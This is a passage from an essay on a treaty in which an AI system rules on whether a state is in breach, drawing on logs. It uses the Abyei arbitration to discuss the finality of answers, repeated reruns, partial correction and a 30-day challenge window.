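The parties may reject an answer they promised to treat as final. After the government of Sudan refused the experts' report, the two sides took three years to agree to arbitrate. The arbitrators' award was also final, and this time both sides expressed satisfaction with it, according to *The Abyei Award*, possibly because the SPLM/A kept the tribal reading and the government got a smaller Abyei than the experts had drawn. But the award settled only the boundaries. The peace agreement had left open who counted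 as a resident of Abyei, and the vote planned for 2011 did not take place that year.

A dispute stays unsettled if either side can always reopen the answer. Suppose the system gives a wrong answer at random in 5% of runs, and the loser may ask for a new run as often as it likes. After 20 runs, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the loser can stop as soon as one appears and claim victory. Unlimited reruns would leave B unsure whether it could rely on a "no" and A defending itself indefinitely.

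Partial correction is a compromise between these extremes. The government of Sudan argued that if the experts had exceeded their mandate at all, their whole report had to be set aside. The arbitrators decided to annul as little as possible, since one boundary line could remain valid even if another was annulled. They cited a 1910 arbitration between the United States and Venezuela, in which the tribunal had treated separate claims the same way. Similarly, if arbitrators correct the system's reading of "synthetic data", A and B could keep its finding about who was responsible for the job.

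The treaty might allow each state one challenge within 30 days, on specified grounds. These could include the wrong model or wording, a missing document, a mistaken reading and an unreasonable application to the facts. During that time, neither state would impose sanctions or take other steps that are hard to reverse. After 30 days the answer would stand, and a better reading would change only the list for future sessions. Forged logs need an exception, because otherwise A would benefit from hiding a forgery until the deadline passed.

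This arrangement puts more of the risk on B. If the system wrongly finds A in breach, A can recognise the mistake from its own logs and challenge it in time, but if the system wrongly clears A, B may not suspect anything for a year. B can partly protect itself by insisting on regular inspections, so that a final "no" about 2027 does not prevent it from asking about 2028.

A challenge may also require a new run on the same logs, which the environment has erased. A could keep an encrypted copy that opens only with keys from both states, and the environment could check it against the original hash. A would destroy the copy after the 30 days. Until then, A's secrets would be slightly less safe, but without the copy, A might have no way to challenge a wrong "yes".
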